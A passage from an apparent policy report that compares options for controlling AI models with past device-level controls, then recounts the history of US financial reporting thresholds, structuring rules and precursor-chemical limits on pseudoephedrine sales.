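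In "Bugs in Our Pockets" (2021), fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, argued that criminals could evade such scanning, that attackers could exploit it, and that users couldn't check what it was looking for. They were particularly concerned that once the software was on every device, a government could have it search for new material by changing the list, or extend it from files that people share to everything they store.

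In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have forced messaging services, including those with end-to-end encryption, to search for child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a position that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies continue to scan voluntarily. The Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate the final text, but after three and a half years of debate neither supported compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, even to detect one of the most widely condemned crimes.

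AI models would be harder to scan for than known photographs. Software could recognise the exact file of a banned model, but rounding its parameters or training it a little further would produce a different file. Software that looked for dangerous use instead would have to read users' prompts and the model's answers.

Currency detection is a device-level control that most people never notice. Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, partly because they recognise a pattern of small circles that central banks print on them. Adobe added a similar check to Photoshop in 2003, using software from a group of central banks. The check blocks the copy without reporting the attempt to anyone. It is narrow because central banks design the notes and can put a marker on them, whereas a dangerous request to an AI model carries no such marker.

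Many colour laser printers also print tiny yellow dots on every page that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers introduced the dots to help investigators trace counterfeit money, but the same dots can help identify who printed a political leaflet or a leaked document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one version in 2005.

In early 2026, lawmakers in New York, Washington State and California considered requiring new 3D printers to recognise and refuse designs for gun parts. These designs are harder to detect than banknotes, which all look alike. A gun part may resemble an ordinary bracket or tube, and a user can change its shape or print it in pieces. Many printers also run open-source software that their owners can replace. A similar rule for AI on general-purpose computers would face the same difficulties, and making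 it effective might require banning machines that let their owners install any software they like.

Device rules that collect very little information can pass more easily. A California law signed in October 2025 and taking effect in January 2027 requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during set-up and send an age range to apps. The law shows that legislators are willing to put duties on operating systems, but the owner only types in an age, which is much less intrusive than inspecting what a computer is doing.

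### Alternatives to monitoring devices

Stopping dangerous models before release is the alternative that least affects ordinary users, but it works only if nearly every capable developer takes part. According to the House committee, an American AI company reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Americans had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a slightly longer gap across several hacking tests. Holding a model back therefore delayed the general release of similar capabilities by about half a year.

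Even half a year is useful if defenders use it well. Moonshot's rule is to avoid extending what attackers can do, and the company says K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Defenders who can use those models get a head start. The Firefox attacks also suggest that software companies could help by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

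Protecting the target of an attack often means monitoring somebody, but usually not the person using the AI. Banks look for suspicious payments, companies watch their own networks for intruders, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. These checks work whether an attacker used a local model, a rented one or no AI at all. They are less helpful against harm with no identifiable target, such as large-scale political deception.

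Governments can also forbid something on personal computers without inspecting every computer. A bill that the UK government introduced in February 2025 would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI tool designed to create sexual images of children. Police would find offenders the same way they find people who possess such images, through tips, undercover work, evidence from online services and searches of particular suspects' devices. They would miss many people who never share anything, but societies accept that result for most crimes because the alternative is to search everybody.

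Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. It is unlikely to stop a suicidal attacker or a hostile government, and it is useless after harm that the world couldn't recover from. Accepting some leakage is also unworkable when the possible harm is that severe. A government can tolerate a thousand extra cases of fraud while it improves its defences, but it can't tolerate even one engineered pandemic.

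### Bills on Chinese models

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 is the closest the United States has come to banning downloads. It would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, with a prison sentence of up to 20 years, and its wording was broad enough to cover downloading a DeepSeek model. It went to committee and has not become law. Zhou found no general ban on the commercial use of Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban that summer and "declined it".

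Later bills focus on what the government buys and uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and name ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, for example by fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation. Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a third approach, in which the government would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

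None of these purchasing rules requires monitoring at home. Agencies can inspect their own systems and require suppliers to state which models they use. However, the House committee's account of renamed and adapted models suggests that many suppliers won't know. A contractor might search its employees' work computers for banned models, but it would be monitoring devices that it owns.

The government could enforce a general download ban against large hosts and companies that openly offered Chinese models, and many people would stop using those models. It would have to search personal computers to find every private copy. Governments have accepted the same gap in copyright enforcement for decades because they wanted to reduce copying and could do that without eliminating it.

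### Aims that require endpoint surveillance

A government can test open-weight models before release to learn what developers are about to publish. It can delay the spread of an ability through release rules, data removal and limits on distillation. Keeping Chinese models out of public agencies requires control over purchasing, and reducing ordinary misuse requires policing and better-protected targets. Some private copies would remain in use, but that would not defeat any of these aims.

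Monitoring personal devices becomes necessary when the aim is to stop everyone from using a public model that can run on a home computer, and there is no later chance to intervene. The monitoring would have to cover nearly all such computers in nearly all countries and keep owners from removing it. Even then, someone with an old machine might evade it. Barnett's preference for preventing such models from being trained follows from this, because after release a government could choose only between a very intrusive system that might fail and no reliable prevention.

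A person who makes abusive images at home and never shares them may not contact a seller, a victim or an online service, in which case only a search of the device would reveal the crime. Preventing all such acts would require scanning everyone's devices. The UK bill and the EU governments' 2025 position suggest that lawmakers are more likely to make the conduct illegal and accept that some of it will go undetected.

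## US financial reporting thresholds for payment platforms and crypto transfers

Banks and other financial firms in the United States have had to report customers' cash payments above $10,000 since 1972, long enough to show what can happen to a monitoring threshold after a government sets it. Since 2020, federal authorities have tried several times to lower financial reporting thresholds or extend them to new kinds of payment. Most of these attempts failed or survive only in part. Meanwhile, without any vote by legislators, inflation has cut the real value of the $10,000 threshold by more than 85%.

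| Payments | Threshold before | Change or proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales through payment platforms | $20,000 and 200 transactions a year | $600, enacted 2021 | Old threshold restored July 2025 |
| Records of money transfers | $3,000 | $250 for cross-border transfers, proposed 2020 | Withdrawn November 2026 |
| Crypto transfers to and from self-held wallets | None specific to these wallets | Records above $3,000 and reports above $10,000, proposed 2020 | Withdrawn October 2026 |
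| Trades on decentralised crypto exchanges | None | Tax reports from 2027, finalised 2024 | Repealed April 2025 |
| Cash at border money-transfer shops | Above $10,000 | Above $200 in named areas, March 2025 | $1,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico |

### Payment platforms

When people sell things through a site such as eBay or take payment through an app such as PayPal, the company may have to report how much they received to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year on Form 1099-K. It also sends the seller a copy. Congress created this requirement in 2008, starting with payments made in 2011. The IRS uses the form to check the seller's tax return, but the form shows only the gross amount, not the seller's profit.

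The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 190, the "Saving Gig Economy Taxpayers Act"* (2024) explains that card payments and platform payments have different reporting rules. A bank that processes card payments for a shop must report them from the first dollar. A platform originally had to report a seller only if the seller both received more than $20,000 and had more than 200 transactions in the year, so it would not have had to report a dealer who sold 150 antiques for $500,000.

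The American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law passed in March 2021, lowered the reporting threshold for payment platforms to $600 and removed the minimum number of transactions, starting with payments made in 2022. It also clarified that gifts, shared bills and other personal transfers didn't count.

The $600 figure came from an older rule requiring businesses to report payments to independent contractors. Richard Neal, who chaired the House tax committee, told Law360 he hoped matching the two thresholds would reduce tax underpayment by some self-employed workers. John Yarmuth, the House budget chairman, said the change "wasn't intended to be a revenue raiser" and was meant to clear up an ambiguity. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, nevertheless expected it to raise $8.4 billion over ten years.

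The number of forms was a bigger problem than the revenue estimate suggested. According to Brady (2023), *New IRS Data Still Vastly Underestimates the Increasing 1099-K Burden on Taxpayers*, the IRS first expected companies to send 16 million forms and later raised its projection for the 2024 filing season to 44 million. Brady, writing for a taxpayers' group, complained that the IRS hadn't raised its estimate of compliance costs to match, although millions of recipients had never seen the form before.

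An extra billion dollars a year in tax, spread over 44 million forms, is about $23 a form. The revenue per additional form would have been higher, because some of the 44 million would have gone out under the old threshold anyway. But many recipients would have owed nothing. For example, someone who sold a used sofa for $700 after buying it for $1,500 had no taxable profit, but would still have received a form and might have had to explain it on a tax return.

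The IRS never applied the $600 threshold. It let platforms keep the old one for 2022 and again for 2023, citing the complexity of the change. It then set an interim threshold of $5,000 for 2024 and planned to lower it to $2,500 for 2025 and $600 for 2026. In *Will the IRS Save Democrats from Implementation of Their Own Unpopular 1099-K* (2024), the Republican majority of the House Ways and Means Committee attacked both the threshold and the delays. It argued that the law gave the IRS no authority to postpone the change or set a different amount, and that taxpayers couldn't tell when the rule would start.

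Some Democrats also wanted to raise the $600 threshold, though they disagreed with Republicans about how much. The National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Must Act to Rein in the IRS* reports that Dan Kildee, a Democrat on the committee, agreed that $600 was too low and had proposed $5,000 with another Democrat, Chris Pappas. Kildee offered this as an amendment to the Republican bill but withdrew it when no Republicans on the committee supported it.

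Congress retroactively restored the old threshold in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The IRS (2025) confirmed that October that platforms again had to report only sellers with more than $20,000 in payments and more than 200 transactions. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Eliminates Democrats Onerous IRS Reporting Requirement* (2025) argued for repeal mainly on grounds of fairness, citing an estimate that people earning less than $200,000 would bear over 90% of the tax burden. The same act raised the threshold for reporting payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000.

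The Joint Committee on Taxation had estimated in 2024 that returning to the old threshold would cost $10 billion over ten years, a small amount for a federal government that collects about $5 trillion a year. The new $600 threshold would also have affected millions of people, who would receive the form and could complain to their representatives. Because the IRS kept delaying the new threshold, neither the government nor the platforms had come to rely on it by the time Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

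The reversal applied only to federal tax. Massachusetts and Vermont, for example, had set their own thresholds at $600 several years before Congress did.

### Crypto transfers and brokers

Two US rules cover transfers of $3,000 or more. One requires banks and money-transfer companies to keep records, and the other, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass some of that information to the next institution that handles the money. The $3,000 threshold dates from 1995. Consumer prices had roughly doubled by 2023, so the rules then covered payments worth as little as about $1,500 in 1995 dollars.

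In 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs most financial crime reporting, proposed cutting both thresholds to $250 for transfers that start or end outside the United States. The Federal Reserve joined the record-keeping part of the proposal. The two agencies also proposed stating explicitly that the rules covered cryptocurrency transfers, both domestic and international.

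EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many with similar form-letter text. Some commenters warned that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and make it harder to send money to relatives abroad, which might push people toward less supervised services. Others thought inflation justified a higher threshold. The agencies withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026, citing the years that had passed and changes in crypto markets and the law. Both thresholds remain at $3,000, and lowering them would require another round of public comment.

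A separate proposal in December 2020 covered self-held wallets, which let people control their cryptocurrency without a bank or exchange holding it. Banks and exchanges would have had to keep records of customers' transfers above $3,000 to or from these wallets and report those above $10,000. Critics objected that wallet users would lose privacy and that banks and exchanges often couldn't find out who was at the other end of a transfer. The rule would have applied only to banks and exchanges, so it would not have covered transfers directly between two self-held wallets.

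FinCEN (2026) withdrew this proposal on 5 October, together with one aimed at crypto mixing services, which combine many people's coins to obscure each coin's origin. It said it had considered the comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. A later administration with different priorities could therefore propose similar rules.

Congress went further with tax reporting in the infrastructure law of November 2021, which extended the definition of a broker to anyone who regularly provides a paid service that transfers digital assets for other people. These brokers have to report customers' sales to the IRS, much as stockbrokers do. The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the law's digital asset provisions to raise about $28 billion over ten years, more than three times its estimate for the $600 platform rule.

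The Treasury wrote the detailed rules in two parts. The first, finalised in July 2024, covered exchanges and other businesses that hold customers' assets. Reporting began with sales made in 2025. There is generally no minimum amount, though some small totals are exempt. For example, an exchange can leave out a customer's ordinary sales of stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady value, if they total $10,000 or less in a year.

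The second part, finalised in December 2024, covered decentralised finance, in which people trade through software that runs automatically on a blockchain, without a company needing to hold their assets. The Treasury applied the reporting duty to businesses that provide the websites and apps that customers use to reach this software, and told them to start collecting data in 2027.

Opponents argued that these businesses often lacked the necessary information about their users and that the duty would push developers abroad. Supporters worried that people could avoid tax reports by moving their trades from an ordinary exchange to a decentralised one. Congress repealed the second part by votes of 292 to 132 in the House and 70 to 28 in the Senate, and Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which prevents an agency from issuing a substantially similar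 rule unless a new law authorises it, so the repeal is harder to undo than FinCEN's withdrawals.

The rules for ordinary exchanges stayed in force, so the 2021 law still greatly widened tax reporting. The law also required businesses to report receiving more than $10,000 in digital assets in a transaction, as they already did with cash. In January 2024 the IRS said businesses didn't have to do this until the government issued regulations.

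### How inflation lowered the cash threshold

Financial institutions must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 set no amount, but required reports to be highly useful to investigators. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Cato Institute, which opposes these reports, traces the figure to a 1945 executive order.

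If prices rise at a rate i each year, a fixed threshold of $10,000 is worth

10,000 / (1 + i)^t

after t years, measured in the prices of the starting year. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's auditors, $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. That implies average inflation of about 4% a year, which halves the threshold's real value every 18 years. By 2023 the threshold was worth about $1,370 in 1972 money. If prices have since risen by 3% a year, an indexed threshold would now be about $80,000, and the actual one is worth about $1,260 in 1972 money. A duty that began with unusually large payments now applies to the price of a used car, just as a fixed training threshold covers more developers when chips get cheaper.

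The number of reports rose 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation lowered the threshold in real terms, which GAO says may have contributed to the rise. Software also became better than bank tellers at noticing when several payments add up to more than $10,000, and Congress and regulators have extended the reporting duty to new types of business since 1972. Some rule changes and the move from cash to cards during the pandemic probably reduced the number of reports.

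Indexing the $10,000 threshold to inflation from the start would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even doubling it to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, to about 7.3 million, because so many payments are only slightly above $10,000.

Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main search system to open about 5.4% of the reports filed in that period. FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40, or $71 million for all the reports filed in 2023. Bank and credit union representatives who thought this was too low gave GAO figures between $10 and $81 per report, which would bring the total to between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

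Police and prosecutors mostly want to keep the threshold where it is. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access to the reports, 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help them. Most reports go unread when they arrive, but an investigator may need one years later to show where a suspect's money went. Tax investigators told GAO that a higher threshold would give them fewer leads.

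The IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) counts about a million searches of cash reports by its criminal investigators in fiscal year 2025. However, among its investigations that began with one of three kinds of financial report, only 9.2% began with a cash report, while 89.3% began with a report of suspicious activity. Cash reports thus seem more useful for checking people already under investigation than for finding new suspects.

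GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold or exempting more low-risk businesses, and FinCEN agreed. A law that took effect in January 2021 had already required the Treasury to review the threshold within a year. By July 2024 the review was two and a half years late.

Bills in the House and Senate would raise the threshold to $30,000. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group, supports the House version, the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, which would also index the amount to inflation. The group reports that at a meeting with the industry, government officials raised concerns about a higher threshold. According to congress.wiki (2025), the Senate version, the STREAMLINE Act of October 2025, would give the Treasury 180 days to make the change and require an inflation adjustment every five years. It would also raise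 two thresholds for reporting suspicious activity, from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000.

The $10,000 threshold was still in force in September 2026. Even at $30,000, it would be worth less than half of what $10,000 was worth in 1972. Indexing would matter more over time, because inflation would no longer reduce the threshold's real value and any further reduction would require a deliberate decision.

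### Splitting payments to stay below a threshold

People can easily avoid any fixed reporting threshold by splitting up their money. Someone with $100,000 in cash can make ten deposits of $10,000 on different days, none of which exceeds the threshold. US law calls this structuring. It takes little more than the time to visit banks, and several helpers can share the visits.

In 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure cash transactions, or split them to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, even if the money is legal. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up a person's cash transactions over a business day, including those at different branches. A 1988 law required records of people who used between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash to buy cashier's checks, money orders and similar products, which money launderers had been buying in small amounts. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury also require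 reports of suspicious activity. These reports start below $10,000 and cover payments that seem designed to stay under the cash threshold.

The effort to stop customers from splitting payments created new duties below $10,000 but left the original threshold unchanged. It also led some banks to collect information on much smaller payments than the law specified, because a bank may not know at the first deposit that a customer will make three more that day. One large bank told GAO that it recorded who was making any cash payment of $500 or more, and another representative said many banks did so for every cash payment. Most of this information is never reported to the government.

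In 2023, financial institutions filed more than 500,000 reports of customers suspected of splitting cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. Some of these customers may have had nothing to hide. Bank staff told GAO that people sometimes split a large payment when the bank asks for personal details, because they find the questions intrusive. Doing so may be a federal crime, and the bank must then report them as suspicious, in more detail than an ordinary cash report would have contained.

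The IRS used to seize money from people it suspected of splitting deposits, without having to show that they had committed any other crime. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general found that in 91% of the cases it sampled, the money appeared to come from legal sources. The splitting itself is still illegal, but a 2019 law limits these IRS seizures mainly to money from illegal sources or money split to conceal another crime.

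Sellers can also split their income across payment platforms. Each platform applies the $20,000 test separately, so a seller who receives $19,000 through each of three platforms gets no Form 1099-K. The $600 threshold would have made this much harder. But splitting sales is less useful than splitting cash deposits to hide drug money, because the seller still owes the same tax and the IRS can find the income in an audit.

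### The border order

Splitting a transfer to avoid reporting takes more work when the threshold is lower. Moving $100,000 unreported takes 10 payments if reporting starts above $10,000, and 500 if it starts above $200. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered money-transfer shops, currency exchanges and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, in order to track drug cartels' money. The ZIP codes were in five Texas and two California counties and had more than a million residents.

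FinCEN could act quickly because the Bank Secrecy Act lets it issue a geographic targeting order, which adds reporting duties in a specific area for up to 180 days and can be renewed. The order applied only to certain types of business, and Midpage's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025) notes that it did not cover banks. A customer who wanted to avoid being reported could therefore go to a bank, or to the same type of business in a ZIP code that FinCEN hadn't named.

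Businesses sued over the order in San Antonio, San Diego and El Paso. A trade association and ten businesses brought the San Antonio case, and two firms, Valuta Corporation and Payan's Fuel Center, brought the El Paso case. By late June 2025, judges in all three cities had ruled against it, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that represented some of the businesses. The San Antonio injunction protected only the parties to the case, while the San Diego injunction covered every affected business in the district.

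The government appealed the San Diego ruling and lost two to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). According to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), the judges thought the order was probably a general rule because it applied to every business of a certain kind and relied on general findings about cartels. FinCEN should therefore have asked for public comments first. It had also failed to show that it had considered the cost of compliance.

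The reports could be a severe burden for a small shop. Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego business with one owner, estimated that they would take 14.8 to 17.26 extra hours of work a day. In the one week the order was in effect there, the shop lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom the owner explained the new requirements. A competitor five minutes' drive away didn't have to follow them. The dissenting judge thought the shop hadn't given enough evidence of lasting harm to justify an injunction at that stage.

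The court upheld only a preliminary injunction, so the case continues. *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (Papers, Please!, 2026) says the judges didn't decide whether the order violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The ruling therefore leaves open whether FinCEN could impose a $200 threshold after asking for comments and weighing the costs.

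FinCEN changed the order in September 2025 without waiting for the appeal. It raised the reporting threshold from $200 to $1,000, partly to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. It also extended the order from selected ZIP codes to entire counties, which brought many more businesses under it.

FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), the version that took effect in March, covered seven counties in Arizona and New Mexico and five in Texas. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, has more than four million residents. The order also listed 11 ZIP codes in California, but the San Diego injunction already exempted the businesses there.

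In September 2026 FinCEN dropped the $1,000 reporting threshold in Arizona and California but kept it in eight Texas and New Mexico counties. It will expire there on 1 March 2027 unless FinCEN renews it. Businesses that won injunctions in Texas are still exempt. FinCEN built its reporting system for the ordinary $10,000 threshold, so in its order it tells businesses to ignore any warning that a transaction is below that amount.

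FinCEN has used the same power far from the border. Faegre Drinker's *FinCEN Narrows Minnesota Geographic Targeting Order* describes an order requiring certain financial institutions in Minnesota to report international transfers of $3,000 or more, whether or not they look suspicious. FinCEN later narrowed the order by granting exemptions.

These orders are temporary and apply only in named places, so a low threshold in Texas doesn't automatically become the national one. But FinCEN has issued four border orders, and each new threshold gives people another amount to stay below. In the latest order, FinCEN encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting payments to stay under $1,000.

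## Controls on drug precursors, from bulk sales to pharmacy logbooks

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports hasn't changed since 1972, but the amount of some cold medicines that Americans can buy without leaving a record has fallen almost to nothing. These medicines contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also precursors (starting ingredients) for methamphetamine. In 1989, federal record-keeping rules covered only ephedrine sales of at least one kilogram and exempted finished medicines. Since 2006, shops have had to identify nearly everyone who buys more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, a quarter of the maximum daily dose.

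Congress passed five acts as it extended precursor controls from bulk sales to pharmacy purchases. Most of them closed a gap that an earlier act had left for the sake of ordinary buyers.

| Act | Where duties began | Who it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1 kg of ephedrine | Firms trading in the bulk chemical | Finished medicines |
| 1993 | 1 kg, which regulators cut to zero in 1994 | Sellers of medicines with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine, and ephedrine mixed with other drugs |
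| 1996 | 24 g a sale in shops or by mail | Sellers of all these medicines | Pseudoephedrine that shops sold in ordinary blister packs |
| 2000 | 9 g a sale for pseudoephedrine | The same sellers | The same blister packs |
| 2005 | Any sale above 60 mg, with limits of 3.6 g a day and 9 g in 30 days | Every shop and every buyer | Groups whose members each buy the legal amount |

### From bulk chemicals to tablets

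The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required chemical firms to record and report large sales. The original threshold for ephedrine was one kilogram, the amount in more than 48,800 ordinary tablets. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) wrote in the Federal Register (2003) that the act worked at first, but that traffickers soon found they could buy products it exempted. Illegal laboratories began using millions of ephedrine tablets.

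The *Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* ended the exemption for medicines whose only significant ingredient was ephedrine. It required distributors to register and let the Attorney General remove the exemption from other medicines if people were using them to make illegal drugs. Pseudoephedrine stayed exempt because its known illegal use was still fairly rare, according to the DEA's *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1996). The act also left the one-kilogram threshold in place, so a dealer could sell a customer tens of thousands of ephedrine tablets without recording the sale. The DEA abolished that threshold in November 1994, seven months after the act took effect.

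In May 1995 the agency also shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the country's precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, hospital admissions and arrests before and after the shutdowns, using data mainly from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, and the share of arrested people who had used methamphetamine dropped by 55%. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially.

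These effects were large but brief. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* says prices were almost back to normal within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the initial success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made the supply chain nearly as narrow as the one for AI chips. But the factories' products passed through many distributors and shops on the way to patients, and illicit drug makers needed only a small part of the total.

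Methamphetamine producers were already switching to pseudoephedrine. It was found in 22% of the laboratories seized in the first nine months of 1995, and in at least 28% of those seized over the whole year. Almost all of it came from medicines sold without a prescription.

### The blister-pack exemption

In August 1996 the DEA used its new power to end the exemption for many pseudoephedrine medicines. It had proposed a threshold of 24 grams per purchase but raised it to 48 after public comments. That is 976 tablets, or 244 days of the maximum dose for one person. About 750,000 shops would have had no new paperwork unless someone bought more than that at once. The DEA knew of purchases that large. One customer asked a pharmacist for 300 tablets, later for 10,000 and then for another 50,000, and the pharmacist ordered them all.

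The *Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996* became law four days before the rule was due to take effect. It set a threshold of 24 grams, but exempted shops that sold pseudoephedrine in ordinary packs. These could contain up to three grams each and generally had to be blister packs unless the medicine was liquid. Because the exemption depended on the packaging, a customer could buy any number of packs without a record.

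The argument for exempting small packs was that drug makers would find them too much trouble. When the DEA asked for comments on its regulations under the act, some people in the trade argued that illegal laboratories had no interest in packs of two pills. The agency replied in the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996* (2002) that this might be true in shops but not at wholesale, where the quantities were much larger. It also refused to exempt distributors who bought less than a threshold amount each month, because anyone could then have obtained nearly a kilogram of pseudoephedrine a month without a background check.

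Congress tried to stop officials from tightening the retail rules too easily. The Attorney General could apply the 24-gram limit to ordinary packs only after a hearing and a finding that illegal drug makers were widely using them. "Isolated or infrequent use" wasn't enough. The act also said the threshold "may not be lowered" below 24 grams. This bound the Attorney General, but Congress could still change the limits itself. It cut the general threshold to nine grams in 2000 and put limits on ordinary packs in 2005. The sentence forbidding lower thresholds was still in a government compilation of the act in February 2020.

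Formally, shops had to register and keep records at the nine-gram threshold. Most shops refused to sell more than that, so it worked as a sales limit, according to DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). Only two retailers in the country had registered. But Congress had kept the exemption for blister packs, which held much of the pseudoephedrine on sale.

The DEA had partly foreseen what would happen. In its 2002 regulations, it expected better controls on wholesalers to increase the pressure to obtain these medicines from shops. It still decided not to make shops keep combination ephedrine products behind the counter, and said it would watch the problem and act later if necessary.

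### The logbook

In 2004, police recorded 24,155 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment. That April, Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check photo ID and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed retail controls by November 2005, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

Oklahoma exempted gel capsules and liquids from its restrictions on pseudoephedrine sales. Over the next year, sales of pseudoephedrine tablets in the state fell by 35.5%, while sales of the exempt capsules more than doubled. Many of the people buying capsules probably had a cold and didn't want to queue at the pharmacy counter. Even so, the federal act that followed covered tablets, capsules and liquids.

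President Bush signed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 in March 2006. Under the act, a shop may sell a person no more than 3.6 grams of each precursor a day, and nobody may buy more than nine grams in 30 days. Nine grams of pseudoephedrine is 183 tablets of 60 milligrams, or about 45 days at the maximum dose. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook with their name and address, and the shop must keep each entry for at least two years. A false entry can bring up to five years in prison. The only sales exempt from the logbook are single packages containing 60 milligrams or less, or one or two tablets.

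Congress allows shops to disclose the information only to law enforcement authorities, to ensure compliance with the drug laws, or to help recall a product.

The DEA issued its retail regulations as an interim measure in September 2006, and they remained interim until DEA (2020) made them final. In 2010, DEA's *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* abolished the wholesale thresholds for imports, exports and domestic distribution. Over time, the controls came to cover smaller amounts and more parties, as duties extended from chemical firms to pharmacies and finally to patients.

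With paper logbooks, one shop couldn't see what a customer had bought at another. The 30-day limit applied to the buyer, while ordinary shops had to enforce only the daily limit. The DEA didn't require a chain to check whether someone had bought the medicine at several of its branches on the same day. A person who exceeded the limit by going from shop to shop was breaking the law, but police would have had to collect and compare the logbooks to find out.

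### Blocking sales in real time

Electronic systems solved that problem by putting the logbooks in a shared database. The shop enters a customer's details and gets an alert to refuse the sale if the customer has reached the limit. By December 2012, 19 states used such systems, and 17 of them shared one, the National Precursor Log Exchange, which the medicines' manufacturers paid for. In 2011 it recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 others, or 2.7% of all attempted purchases, according to GAO.

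Police can also request an alert when a particular person buys pseudoephedrine. In one Tennessee case, an alert led investigators to a buyer who had sold the medicine to an illegal drug maker in Mississippi. Officers in Tennessee and Indiana still missed their older systems, which let an illegal purchase go ahead and then reported it. Police could use that offence to get a search warrant, but they lost this option once the system began refusing such sales.

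Laboratory incidents rose anyway. The national count had fallen to 6,951 in 2007 but reached 15,314 in 2010. Kentucky, which introduced electronic tracking in June 2008, went from 442 incidents that year to 1,758 in 2011. Tennessee, which had used it since 2006, went from 603 in 2007 to 2,326 in 2011.

GAO gives two main reasons. The first is that drug makers had found a simpler way to produce small batches, using less medicine and equipment. Amounts that had seemed too small to matter were now enough, and better algorithms affect compute thresholds in much the same way. The second is "smurfing", in which several people each buy the legal amount and hand it over to a drug maker, much as helpers can split up a cash deposit. A box of medicine that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Organisers recruited students, homeless people and the elderly, among others.

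Some groups also used false identification. In 2012, Tennessee police found that at least eight people had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked only one purchase. Under the federal limit, eight people using their real names could have bought about 650 grams in the same period, so the false identities may have helped the buyers avoid attention more than get extra medicine.

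It takes 112 people, each buying nine grams, to collect a kilogram in a month. Organising them is a lot of work, but a drug maker can use that kilogram just as well as one from a single supplier. For inference, small computing clusters are likewise as useful together as one large cluster with the same total capacity, but they are less useful for training.

### Prescription rules and their repeal

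Oregon went further in July 2006 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Mississippi did the same in July 2010, and so did 63 cities and counties in Missouri. Oregon's laboratory incidents fell from 232 in 2005 to 11 in 2011, and Mississippi's fell from 937 in 2010 to 321 in 2011.

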